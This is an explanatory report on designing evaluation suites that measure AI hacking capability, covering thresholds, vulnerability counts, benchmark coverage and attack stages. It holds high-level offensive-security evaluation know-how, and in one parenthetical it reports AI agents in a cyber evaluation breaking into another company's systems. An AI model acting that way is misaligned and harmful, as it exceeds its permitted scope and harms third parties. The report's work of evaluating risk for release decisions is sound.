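# Assembling evaluation suites for AI cybersecurity capability: vulnerability types, difficulty levels and overlap

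## What a cyber evaluation suite is for

A cyber evaluation suite is a collection of security challenges that evaluators give an AI system to judge how dangerous its hacking abilities are. Each challenge has a target system, an objective and a way to check success. Developers run suites before they release a model, and government institutes run them on models that developers share for testing. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "suite" only for a collection that informs one specific decision about risk. This narrower definition is more useful because a score means little unless evaluators have specified the decision it will inform.

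When a model scores low on a cyber evaluation suite, its developer would like to conclude that the model lacks the ability to exploit software flaws and is therefore safe to release as far as cyber risk is concerned. Software contains far more flaws than any suite can include, so that conclusion covers much more than the challenges the model attempted. How far to trust it depends on which challenges the builders chose, how hard they are, and how many test the same thing.

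### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone do what its owner meant to prevent, such as reading private files or running their own programs. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are different skills, and a suite may test either. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't know about, so no fix for it exists.

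Two public lists help people talk about flaws consistently. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives an identifier to each publicly known vulnerability in a particular product. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists kinds of flaw, such as a program writing past the end of the memory set aside for it. Many CVE entries can share one CWE entry. "Vulnerability type" here means a kind of flaw, usually as named in CWE.

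The system under test is often an AI agent, a language model that uses tools such as a command line and chooses each action based on the result of the last, until it finishes or gives up. Much of the testing uses capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which come from human hacking competitions. Mahmoud Ghanem of AISI, the UK government institute that tests advanced models, describes the set-up in a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025). The player connects to a vulnerable server that holds a hidden string, the flag, and scores by returning it. Grading is easy because a program only has to compare two strings, but the result is pass or fail, so an agent that completes most of the challenge gets no credit.

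A cyber range is a larger simulated environment, with several machines on a realistic network. The agent may have to explore, backtrack and use what it learned on one machine to attack another, and evaluators can check for effects other than a captured string. Ghanem attributes AISI's move towards ranges to the limits of typical CTF challenges: most run only on Linux servers, every machine is visible to every other, and hardly any include the monitoring that a real attacker would have to evade. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns in a report that ranges without defenders may also misrepresent real conditions.

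### From a decision to a threshold

Gekker and colleagues, who work at the evaluation firm Pattern Labs, recommend building a suite by starting from the decision it will inform and deriving the challenges last, rather than gathering whatever challenges are available. They are offering practitioners' advice and leave experimental validation to future work. But the case for this order is mostly logical, and their running example illustrates it well. In it, a decision maker must choose whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might help software developers without security training attack critical infrastructure.

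The chain begins with the decision. The builders need to know whether the suite's output will be the only basis for it or one input among several, and whether experts will study the results or a system will turn them straight into a verdict. In the example, experts study them, and the decision maker cares only about the coming year and about infrastructure in one jurisdiction. These limits reduce the work, since a jurisdiction with no nuclear plants doesn't need a nuclear scenario. The builders also need to know which risk the decision depends on: the whole risk from the system, the increase over what attackers can already do with other technology, or the risk that remains if the system's safeguards hold.

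The next step is the threat model, which describes who might use the system to cause harm, and against what. The example narrows this to insiders, meaning developers who work for the infrastructure operators. A risk scenario makes the threat model concrete by adding details such as a class of target and a time frame. For instance, "AI helps security experts build weapons that only states could build before" is a threat model. In one of the paper's scenarios for it, an expert with a grudge builds malware on a par with Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and uses it to attack a reactor.

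The builders use the scenario to identify the critical capability, an ability that would make a decisive difference to the attacker. Gekker and colleagues look for abilities that remove a bottleneck, handle the hardest part of the work, or let an attacker operate at much greater scale. The scenario assumes the attackers are insiders, employed developers who already know how to program and how the plant works, so neither skill is critical. Scouting the target from outside isn't critical either, since the attacker would probably start from within its network. That leaves lateral movement, the ability to get from one machine on a network to other, more important ones while still being able to run malicious code. If the decision maker had worried about outsiders, scouting would have been critical too, and a suite built for insiders would not have tested it.

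Vulnerability research, the systematic search for flaws, could count as one capability or as a separate capability for each vulnerability type. The paper recommends whichever division suits the decision and allows efficient testing. A model's failure on one type of flaw is some evidence about its ability on the others if they are treated as one capability, but it may be no evidence if they are treated as separate.

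The last link is the capability threshold, the level at which the capability becomes dangerous. For the insider case, the paper proposes that the system can generate code that moves through the network and causes damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time. The figure is illustrative, but it shows how a threshold affects the suite's design. A model exactly at that level would fail ten independent attempts in a row about 35% of the time, and it takes 29 straight failures to bring the chance below 5%. A handful of failures would therefore be weak evidence that a model is below the threshold. The example also leaves some of the difficulty open. The paper first considers requiring that standard security products probably fail to notice the attack, then suggests tailoring the final threshold to the products the jurisdiction's infrastructure must use. This choice matters because a model that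 passes on an unmonitored network might fail on a monitored one.

Gekker and colleagues ask that a threshold be reasonably easy to measure, correspond closely to the threat model, and leave experts little room to dispute whether a model has crossed it. They would much rather have that dispute while designing the suite than after seeing the results. Partly for this reason, they favour capability thresholds over risk thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same trade-off: risk thresholds address what people care about, but future risk is very hard to estimate, while training compute is easy to measure but only loosely connected to danger. Capability thresholds fall between the two and have become the most common kind in developers' cyber policies.

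### Two errors and who pays for them

A suite can mislead its users by missing a dangerous capability or by raising a false alarm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards, asks for evaluations with "high precision and high recall". High recall means that the evaluations flag most of the models that are over the threshold, and high precision means that most of the models they flag are over it. Making a test for danger stricter tends to improve one and worsen the other. When few models have come near a threshold, there are too few past results to estimate either rate, so confidence in a suite has to come mainly from how its builders put it together.

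When a suite misses a dangerous capability, the worst harm falls on people who had no say in the release decision, namely those who run or depend on the systems that attackers then reach. OpenAI's framework concerns harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The developer is also at risk, since the framework lists the company's own infrastructure among the possible targets, but unlike the people outside it, the developer earns money from a release.

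A false alarm costs the developer first. In August 2026 OpenAI's evaluations of Astra, a model then in development, led the company to say that it could not rule out the most dangerous level of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it then paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing cost of its monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. The alarm was not false, as OpenAI later concluded, but a false one would have set off the same measures. (Some of that summer's delay had another cause, an incident in which AI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into another company's systems.)

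False alarms also harm defenders, who use the same skill to find flaws as attackers do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the model's extra safety checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) lists government agencies and businesses among those affected. When a false alarm keeps defenders from using a capable tool, flaws stay open. Gekker and colleagues add that, over time, an evaluation that is too strict may lose people's trust, and they may then ignore it when the danger is real.

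OpenAI's framework is cautious in some places but not in others. It treats the result of any one-time effort to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, and in Astra's case "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger action. But if a model stays below preset scores on the automated evaluations, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend nothing further. That is an inability argument, a case that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, and a dangerous capability that the evaluations missed would most easily go unnoticed at this step.

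### A real threshold and its wording

OpenAI's framework sets two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that, equipped with tools and "without human intervention", it can find zero-days of "all severity levels" and build working exploits for them, and can do so against "many hardened" critical systems in real use. The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". The wording dates from April 2025. OpenAI repeated it in August and September 2026 but has also said it will revise the framework.

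Either route is enough for a model to reach Critical, so anyone who claims that a model is below Critical has to rule out both. A suite made up entirely of exploit-building challenges tests only one of them.

"Many" in the threshold refers to the range of systems a model can break into, but the threshold gives no number. A model that can break into one or two hardened systems is presumably still below the threshold, so a suite has to support an estimate of how widely the model would succeed across untested systems, not just record whether it ever succeeds. Even a positive finding requires this estimate. The expert-led tests that OpenAI reported for Astra, for example, involved a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The framework's stated reason for the threshold is broader still, referring to exploits "for all software".

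A "hardened" system is difficult to attack because its operators have closed the easy ways in, for instance by fixing known flaws and switching off services they do not need. Hardening is a matter of degree, and the High threshold already mentions "reasonably hardened targets", so the difference between the two levels depends partly on the word "reasonably". Other developers have the same problem. Meta's threshold, for example, refers to a corporate network protected by best practice, and the Frontier Model Forum reports limited agreement on what best practice in security is. Builders of a suite therefore have to decide for themselves how hardened their targets should be, and what a model's failure means depends on that decision.

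The phrase "all severity levels" mixes the range of flaws with their difficulty. Severity describes how much damage a flaw allows, and a severe flaw can be easier to find than a minor one. In hardened systems, though, the severe flaws that remain are likely to be hard to find, because defenders look for severe flaws first. The phrase is more sensibly read as "up to and including the most severe", and on that reading a suite of minor flaws could not show that a model had reached the threshold. Read literally, it would mean that a model that found only the most severe flaws fell short of the threshold, which can hardly be the intention. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the threshold in *Path to Astra* does not mention severity.

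Gekker and colleagues ask four things of a suite that has to inform a threshold like this one:

- Coverage: the challenges span the vulnerability types, attack settings and technical details, such as programming language, that could affect a model's performance.
- Chosen difficulty: the builders set the difficulty of the challenges on purpose, often placing some below the threshold to show how close a model is getting.
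- Scoring method: the combined result makes sense to the person who has to act on it, who may not be a security expert.
- Overlap: more than one challenge tests the same part of the capability, so that a single lucky or unlucky result does not decide the outcome.

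## Why no suite can contain every vulnerability

Gekker and colleagues call a suite that contains every vulnerability "essentially impractical", and they need only a few lines to say why: there are a great many flaws, and even flaws of the same type differ in meaningful ways. The conclusion is almost certainly right. The reasons still deserve a closer look, because they determine what could change it. If cost were the only obstacle, a bigger budget or an automatic generator would remove it. A fuller version of the case rests on four claims:

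1. There are too many types of flaw, and too many known flaws, to build a challenge for each.
2. Flaws of one type differ from each other, so one challenge cannot stand in for its whole type.
3. Every challenge takes money and expert time to build, check and run.
4. The set of flaws keeps changing, so a complete suite would not stay complete.

### How many flaws there are

CWE 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, lists 956 weaknesses, according to CWE's *News & Events* (2026). The full list has 1,477 entries because it also includes the groupings and views that organise the weaknesses. In September 2019 there were 808 weaknesses, according to CWE (2019), so the number of weaknesses has grown by about 18% in seven years.

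A well-funded team could build a suite as large as 956 challenges. The team could also skip some CWE entries, since CWE covers hardware as well as software and includes abstract weaknesses that its maintainers discourage people from using to label real flaws. The number of types is therefore weak evidence that an exhaustive suite is impractical, unless each type needs many challenges.

The number of known flaws is a bigger obstacle. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. That is roughly 300 new entries a day. The pace also rose during the year. Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig's *Google* (2026), an article on the news site The Record.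 A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI, so the use of AI is adding to the flaws that suites leave out.

SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) reported that in February the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association of security teams, forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. The actual count has passed the median but is still inside the interval, which was too wide to be much help to anyone planning a suite.

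CVE totals partly reflect how organisations report flaws. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a data page from a research group that tracks AI trends, warns that reporting practices vary and that the Linux project has assigned CVEs to thousands of backported bug fixes. Even if half of this year's entries were noise, about 50,000 flaws would remain.

A better objection is that most of these flaws don't matter. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of them, or some 1,400 of this year's entries. Google counted only 141 that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of the year. A suite of 141 challenges is practical, and one of 1,400 might be too.

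But a suite built this way would record the easier options that attackers chose, and could miss harder attacks that a capable AI system might make possible. It would also consist of flaws that are already public, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns zero-days. There is no list of zero-days to copy.

### Flaws of the same type

In November 2026, OpenAI published *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which describes an automated pipeline that searched the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A single run validated 948 local privilege-escalation flaws, each of which lets someone with a limited account on a machine take full control of it. The run used an unreleased cyber model and cost $1.2 million.

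Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that the system examined 2,308 possible flaws, reproduced 1,724 of them in isolated environments and produced 1,169 working exploits. OpenAI then compared the exploits and the fixes they called for, and counted 948 distinct flaws. The total therefore depends on the rule for deciding when two exploits use the same flaw.

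Local privilege escalation is a type in a looser sense than a CWE entry, because it describes what the attacker gains, whereas CWE mostly sorts flaws by the mistake behind them. The 948 flaws therefore probably belong to several CWE types. Even if they were spread evenly over twenty types, one program would contain about 47 of each.

Comparing the October run with an earlier one gives rough evidence that flaws of one broad type can differ a lot in what they demand of a model. This matters because if all 948 flaws yielded to the same skill, a builder would need only one of them. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found and exploited 166 distinct flaws of this kind in the kernel, at a cost of $513,690. The October run found 5.7 times as many for 2.4 times the money. If the July model's results had grown in proportion to its budget, it would have reached about 390 flaws for the price of the October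 run. So more than half of the 948 were probably harder for the earlier model to find or exploit than the ones it managed. The inference is rough because the kernel changed between the runs and the pipeline may have changed too.

The two runs also show that a list of flaws can be far from complete without a suite's builder being able to tell how many are missing. Turning every flaw from the July run into a challenge would have produced 166 challenges. The October run found at least 782 flaws that were not among them, although some may have entered the kernel between the runs. Nobody knows how many remained undiscovered after October.

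CWE types also vary in breadth, so creating one challenge per type is a poor way to spread effort. CWE's *2025 key insights* (2025) lists 219 CVEs for CWE-269, which covers poor privilege management. Including all the narrower types beneath it would have raised the count to 633. CWE 5.0 also has a new way to record that two types overlap, which its maintainers describe as uncommon. Gekker and colleagues point out that seemingly minor features of a challenge, such as code style, can also change a model's success rate.

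### The cost of a challenge

The work behind a hand-built challenge is easiest to see in an older project. Between January 2019 and August 2020, the security company Cromulence built 25 challenges for a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, that combined human analysts with software to find flaws. According to Cromulence's *ACES Phase I* (2021), each challenge needed these parts:

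- a program with the flaw in it, as source code and in compiled form
- a repaired version of the same program, also in both forms
- a checker that confirms that the program still does its normal job
- a reference solution that works on the flawed version and fails on the repaired one

The team also wrote some of its own tools during those twenty months, so dividing the contract's length by the number of challenges overstates the time each one took. Still, 25 challenges covering five broad groups of weakness are few compared with 300 new CVEs a day.

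Checking the challenges for unintended flaws proved harder than building them to plan. In the final evaluation, the organisers accepted 26 solutions from an expert control team and the teams using the new system. Only 15 used the flaw that Cromulence had planted, while the rest used unintended flaws that its developers had missed despite running automated tests to find and remove them. Cromulence welcomed this because the programme aimed to discover unintended flaws. But such flaws are a serious problem for a suite that reports results by vulnerability type, because a pass on a challenge labelled "memory corruption" may reflect skill at something else. Someone has to read each new model's solutions to find out.

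Running a challenge properly also takes time. On average, solved challenges had received twice as many hours of analysis as unsolved ones. The control team spent thirty hours on one challenge without proving a flaw in it, while the other teams each spent less than an hour on it. A builder who saves money with short runs will therefore record failures that reflect the time allowed more than ability.

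Challenges based on real systems need more equipment. FrontierCyber is a benchmark from Irregular, the evaluation firm formerly called Pattern Labs, where Gekker and colleagues wrote their paper. It tests AI agents on real phones, routers, databases and other software, with their normal defences in place. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, this requires racks of devices, a way to reset each one to the same state, controlled network access, and instruments that record how far an agent got. After a run, experts review the attempts that automatic checks cannot interpret. When Irregular announced the benchmark, it had been building it for six months, and the suite was still growing.

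Computing is the easiest of these costs to estimate. OpenAI's October run cost $1,279 per exploitable flaw, including discovery, validation, exploitation and a proposed fix. At that price, one attempt at each of this year's 100,222 CVEs would cost about $128 million, without repeats. The comparison is crude, because searching a whole kernel differs from attempting a challenge with a set target. Still, a large AI developer could afford that sum, and the price has fallen since the July run, which cost about $3,090 per flaw.

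Of the four claims, the one about cost seems most likely to weaken with time. Expert checking will be the slowest part to improve with more money. Gekker and colleagues also warn builders not to sacrifice quality for quantity, since an evaluator usually learns no more from many poor challenges than from a single good one.

### A moving target

Of the 948 flaws that OpenAI found in October, Linux developers had fixed 61 by the end of the ten days of running and analysis, according to Radar Digital. Another 43 had fixes in preparation, and people were discussing 299 in public. Some of this was the independent work of the Linux community. If a builder had made a challenge from each flaw on the first day, many of those challenges would have been out of date by the end of the ten days.

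Once a flaw is public, security researchers call it an N-day rather than a zero-day. A model may have read about it in training or may look it up during the test, so success no longer shows that the model can discover flaws. Once the software's developers fix the flaw, a challenge that uses the latest version may become impossible to solve, or at least harder.

Builders can keep an old version of the software to avoid the effect of repairs, but this does not avoid the effect of publication. FrontierCyber keeps old versions for some challenges and marks them separately, because exploiting a known flaw and finding a new one are different abilities.

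Irregular handles both kinds of change with what it calls a snapshot, a dated record of everything that defines the benchmark at one time. The snapshot covers the challenges, each system's version and setup, the objectives, the agent's starting position and tools, the method of checking success and the scoring rules. Irregular reports the date with the results and compares models only if they ran on the same snapshot at the same time.

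The models need to run at the same time because public knowledge about the software in a snapshot can change even though the software does not. Suppose one model attempts a snapshot in June and solves 20 of its challenges. In July researchers publish flaws in several of the systems, along with ways to exploit them. In September a second model attempts the same snapshot and solves 26. It may have solved the extra six by using the published information, so nobody can tell from the scores alone whether it is the better hacker. Running both models in September would help, because they could then reach the same public information. They would still not be completely equal if one had finished its training before July and the other after.

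Difficulty can also change even if no one publishes the flaw. Irregular notes that an attack route that once took exceptional skill can become routine as new tools and techniques appear, and that a challenge on a system that keeps receiving updates can become harder as its defences improve. A score on a suite like this therefore depends on when the test was run, more than a score on a mathematics exam does.

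Gekker and colleagues ask builders to estimate a suite's "expected shelf life", the period for which its results will be relevant, and to choose challenges and plan upkeep accordingly. In their running example, the decision maker cares about the coming year, so a suite that would be out of date in three months needs either a maintenance budget or different challenges. Shelf life also limits how long builders can take, because AI capabilities improve fast enough that a suite may be too easy for the latest models by the time it is ready, even if none of its vulnerabilities has become public.

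A suite could still be complete for a fixed date if its builder froze all the software and covered every flaw known on that day. It would measure how well models exploit public flaws in old software, which is a real danger because many organisations are slow to update. But it would become steadily worse at measuring how well models discover new flaws. Change in software and its vulnerabilities is therefore a strong objection to exhaustive suites for zero-day discovery, and a weaker one to exhaustive suites for known flaws.

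### The nearest attempt: Juliet

The Juliet test suite is probably the closest anyone has come to a catalogue of flaws in test form. The US National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software created it, before AI agents existed, to test static analysis tools, which look for flaws in source code without running it. The standards agency NIST distributes the suite. Version 1.3 has 64,099 test cases in C and C++, covering 118 CWE entries, and 28,881 in Java, covering 112.

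Each test case is a small piece of code with one intended flaw, paired with a repaired version of the same code. A good tool flags the flawed version but not the repaired one, so the suite measures false alarms as well as misses. Generating most cases from templates made such large numbers possible. The templates turn a basic flaw into many versions that differ in how the program reaches the flawed line, for instance directly, through a loop or through a second function.

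The C and C++ part covers about an eighth of the weaknesses now listed in CWE. Many of the others concern hardware, other languages or the design of whole systems, and a short C program cannot express them. The C and C++ part averages about 540 cases per weakness type, fewer than the number of privilege-escalation flaws OpenAI found in one program. Most of the 540 are variations on a much smaller number of basic flaws.

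Juliet's user guide acknowledges the main criticisms of the suite, which are that the test code is simpler than natural code and that flaws may occur in it at different rates than in real software. A tool's results on Juliet therefore may not predict its results elsewhere. Testing AI models on Juliet raises a further problem because the original files mark the flaws in comments and use names such as "good" and "bad" for the two versions of the code, and anyone can download them, including people who assemble training data. An evaluator could remove the labels, but the code would still be simple and public.

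Juliet shows that a team can produce tens of thousands of labelled flaws if it accepts small, artificial programs. Such programs are reasonable for comparing analysis tools, but they are a poor test of whether a model can break into hardened systems, where much of the difficulty lies in finding the flaw in a large codebase and getting past the defences around it.

### Whether automatic generation removes the limit

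The objection that machines could now write all the missing challenges is much stronger than it was when Juliet's templates were written, before modern language models. OpenAI's pipeline comes close to mass-producing them. For each of its 948 flaws, it produced a working exploit and a proposed repair in realistic software, the parts that took Cromulence's developers the most specialised work. With a checker added, each flaw could become a challenge for little more than $1,279.

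This considerably weakens the claim about cost but leaves the other obstacles mostly in place. A pipeline that searches real software can supply only the flaws its model can find. A suite built this way would be useful for testing weaker models, since a model that fails it is probably less capable than the one that built it. It would be much less informative about the strongest model, because it would lack the flaws that are slightly too hard for the builder to find. The July pipeline would have missed most of the flaws that the October pipeline found.

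Planting flaws in software with a generator avoids this dependence on discovery, because the generator records where it put them. But a generator produces only the kinds of mistake its designers thought of, and the number of challenges can grow much faster than their variety. Gekker and colleagues say that the value of adding variations depends heavily on how much they differ, and that models are getting better at recognising the underlying problem despite randomised details. Planted flaws also need checking. In challenges that specialists built by hand, 11 of 26 accepted solutions bypassed the intended flaw, so a generator's output would need at least as much scrutiny, and there would be far more of it. OpenAI's researchers still review the pipeline's findings before sending them to the Linux developers.

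Real flaws should also be reported. If someone discovers hundreds of ways to take over Linux machines, keeping them secret to preserve a fresh test would leave the machines' users exposed. But reporting them starts the process of repair and publication that makes a challenge dated.

FrontierCyber suggests another approach, which is to specify objectives instead of listing flaws. Its newer challenges give the agent a system and an objective, such as reading a phone's contacts from a web page, and let it find any route. One challenge then covers every flaw in the system that could lead to the objective, including unknown ones. But the builder doesn't know which vulnerability types the challenge tests, or whether a solution exists within the agent's budget. Irregular also finds that installing one extra app or changing one setting can open or close a route, so there are still too many system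 configurations for a suite to cover.

Whichever method its builders choose, a suite is only a sample of vulnerabilities. No register of undiscovered flaws exists, so the builders can't sample at random and calculate the likely error, as a pollster can with an electoral register. They have to choose challenges by judgement and explain why those challenges represent the rest.

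## Coverage of vulnerability types, settings and attack stages

Builders choose a suite's challenges by judgement, so anyone relying on the results needs to know how much of the field those challenges span. This coverage is the first of the four properties that Gekker and colleagues ask for. People use the word in at least three senses, and the same suite can rate quite differently depending on which sense they use.

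Coverage can mean the number of categories a suite includes, the number of challenges in each category, or the share of real-world risk that the challenges represent. The number of challenges in a category determines how reliable a result in that category is. Under the third definition, a suite with a single vulnerability type could have high coverage if that type causes most of the damage.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) has very different coverage under the first two meanings. It contains 40 flaws in 25 open-source systems, all taken from bug bounty programmes, which pay people to report vulnerabilities. The flaws fall into nine of the ten categories in the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of security risks, so coverage is nearly complete by the first meaning. But three categories hold 31 of the 40 flaws, and four others have one flaw each. Suppose a model could exploit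 30% of the flaws in some category. It would fail a single challenge 70% of the time, but it would fail fourteen independent challenges in a row less than 1% of the time. BountyBench has fourteen flaws in broken access control, so failing to exploit any of them is real evidence that a model is weak in that category. It has only one flaw in cryptographic failures, and failing to exploit it is almost no evidence of weakness there.

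The argument for a much narrower suite uses the third meaning. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,507 challenges that mostly concern memory safety, meaning flaws that let a program read or write memory it should not touch. They justify this focus partly by arguing that such flaws make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. The figure supports the choice for anyone worried about browsers and operating systems, which those companies make and have written largely in C and C++. It is much less relevant to a hospital's booking website, where memory-safety flaws are rarer. Two of the three reports also date from 2019. Anyone making a claim about the share of risk should therefore specify whose risk they mean, based on the decision the suite will inform.

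### Why uneven ability matters

Gekker and colleagues want wide coverage of vulnerability types because models may improve faster on some types than on others, in which case a builder could not test one type and infer the rest. There is now some evidence that progress is uneven.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, gave agents 898 real vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers it, and asked them to build working exploits. The two strongest models in the study were Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded on 157, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded on 120. Their results by kind of target were:

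| Target | Challenges | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Userspace (ordinary programs) | 520 | 107 (21%) | 71 (14%) |
| V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome | 185 | 38 (21%) | 27 (15%) |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 (6%) | 22 (11%) |

A suite made only of kernel challenges would have ranked the two models in the opposite order. The kernel gap is ten challenges, but each model had one attempt at each, and Mythos Preview ran with a slightly different prompt, so chance or the prompt may explain some of the gap. But the same two models led on both ordinary programs and the kernel, where no other model solved more than one challenge. On this evidence, a narrow suite can probably identify the strongest models, but it may be a poor measure of how strong they are elsewhere.

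Across all seven models, the success rate was 6.8% on userspace programs, 6.7% on V8 and 2.7% on the kernel, so the kernel was harder for these models. Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder to exploit than ordinary programs, and the models did have far fewer successes on V8 than on userspace programs. But that difference comes mostly from the suite having almost three times as many userspace challenges as V8 challenges.

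Skill in a related field is an even less reliable guide. Wang and colleagues used CyberGym to test three models specialised for software engineering that did well on SWE-bench, a popular bug-fixing test. None solved more than 2% of the challenges, while the best general-purpose model in the comparison solved 17.9%. The specialised models were fairly small, which may account for part of the gap.

### What a suite can span

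Challenges differ in programming language, kind of target and attack stage, as well as in vulnerability type, which is the dimension people usually have in mind. The first three can change an AI system's result even when the vulnerability type stays the same.

Vulnerability types tend to vary with programming language. C and C++ leave memory management largely to the programmer, so memory-safety flaws are common in them, whereas Python and JavaScript prevent most such flaws but have other kinds. All but three of CyberGym's 1,507 challenges come from projects written mainly in C or C++; two of the others come from a Rust project and one from a Swift project. In BountyBench, by contrast, about three-quarters of the systems are Python projects, most of the rest use JavaScript or TypeScript, and only one, the download tool curl, is in C.

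Access to source code changes the task because it lets an agent read the names and comments that programmers left behind. Without it, the agent has to work out what the program does from the compiled version, which is called reverse engineering. BountyBench provides the code along with its full history of changes. According to Zhang and colleagues, CVE-Bench, a suite of web vulnerabilities, withholds the code even though it focuses on open-source applications. Either choice can be reasonable, since attackers can read the code of open-source software but usually can't read the source of a router's firmware.

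Suites that look alike can also test different stages of the work. In CyberGym's main task, the agent receives a description of a flaw and must produce an input that crashes the program. ExploitGym starts roughly where that ends, since the agent already has the crashing input and must use it to take control of the program. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which has 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects, requires agents to find, reproduce and repair a flaw. None of the three tests what an attacker does after gaining control, such as moving to other machines or staying hidden. Low scores on CyberGym and ExploitGym are therefore evidence of different bottlenecks, though both suites concern memory errors in much the same software.

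The setting also includes the target's defences, so a suite that covers a vulnerability type on unprotected targets does not necessarily cover it on protected ones. The main ExploitGym results come from runs with standard protections switched off. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful attempts with protections on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. The losses varied by model and target. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 17 of its 38 browser exploits, while GPT-5.5 did so on only 3 of 27 in the browser but 8 of 22 in the kernel.

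Ten vulnerability types, five languages, source code present or absent, six kinds of target and seven attack stages would give 4,200 combinations. Many are impossible or unimportant, but the rest still far outnumber the challenges in most suites. In practice, builders cover each of these dimensions separately, so a suite can include every type and every target but still miss an important combination of the two. For example, public suites test reverse engineering on small compiled competition programs and memory errors on large real ones, but they rarely test memory errors in large real programs whose source is unavailable.

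### What the taxonomies classify

Builders usually describe a suite's coverage using an existing classification. These classifications were made for different purposes, so a suite can look complete under one and nearly empty under another.

CWE is the most detailed option for classifying vulnerability types, and BountyBench's 40 flaws have 27 different CWE labels. CWE sorts flaws by the mistake behind them, so it does not cover what the attacker gains, which attack stage the flaw helps with, whether defences are present or how hard the flaw is to find.

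The OWASP Top 10, published by a non-profit software security foundation, lists the most critical risks to web applications. Because the list is short, a result such as "nine out of ten categories covered" is easy to communicate. However, the categories are of different kinds. In the 2021 edition, which BountyBench uses, injection is a type of flaw, while poor logging and outdated components are closer to failures of practice. Memory errors have no category of their own, so CyberGym, which focuses on them, would appear to have much poorer coverage than BountyBench, which includes nearly every category.

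The tenth category, missing from BountyBench, is vulnerable and outdated components. Zhang and colleagues argue that leaving it out is not a gap, because any flaw in an outdated component belongs to some other category. That is right if the aim is to cover types of flaw. But an attacker also needs to recognise that a target runs an old version and match it with a known exploit, and a builder who wants to test that skill would have a reason to include the category.

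Assigning flaws to categories also takes judgement. BountyBench lists flaws labelled CWE-20 (improper input validation) under both broken access control and injection. It has 40 flaws, and several categories contain only one, so reassigning a few flaws could change the number of categories covered.

MITRE ATT&CK, maintained by the same non-profit organisation as CWE, groups attackers' observed behaviour into tactics, which are their immediate goals, and techniques, which are ways of reaching them. It is well suited to describing stages that CWE doesn't cover, such as avoiding detection. But a single technique, such as exploiting an internet-facing application, can involve almost any type of flaw. And because ATT&CK records behaviour already observed, it can't include new methods that a very capable AI system might devise.

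Irregular sorts challenges by the ability they test. Its library has three main groups: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities within a narrow scope, such as one machine; evading security products; and simulated attacks on networks, which require the agent to combine several skills. This scheme is the closest to what people need to know for a release decision, since the groups resemble critical capabilities. But it gives less detail about the flaws themselves. A suite could fill the first group with web flaws alone, and readers could not tell from the label. A builder who wants to describe coverage properly probably needs one classification for flaws and another for what the attacker does with them.

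### Choosing stages by cost

No classification settles which of its categories deserve a challenge. The most detailed public method for choosing attack stages comes from Google DeepMind (2025), which published a framework for evaluating cyber capabilities in April 2025. The framework uses a seven-stage model of an attack that the defence company Lockheed Martin developed:

1. reconnaissance, or learning about the target
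2. weaponization, or preparing malicious code
3. delivery of that code to the target
4. exploitation of a vulnerability
5. installation of a lasting foothold
6. command and control, or communication with the compromised machine
7. actions on objectives, such as stealing data

Google's researchers began with more than 12,000 cases of AI involvement in cyber incidents, taken from the company's threat analysts' records. They chose seven representative kinds of attack from these, including phishing, malware, denial of service and zero-day attacks. They then looked for the stages where attackers spend most of their effort, because AI could reduce the cost of an attack most there. An AI system that did a stage for free would save the attacker only 3% if that stage made up 3% of the attack's cost, but if it made up a third, the saving would change who can afford the attack.

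To check their bottlenecks, the researchers asked ten offensive security experts at Google what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. The attacks included Stuxnet and the 2020 compromise of the software company SolarWinds. The experts estimated the days of work and direct expenses for each stage, and the researchers converted the days to dollars using a salary of $500,000. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

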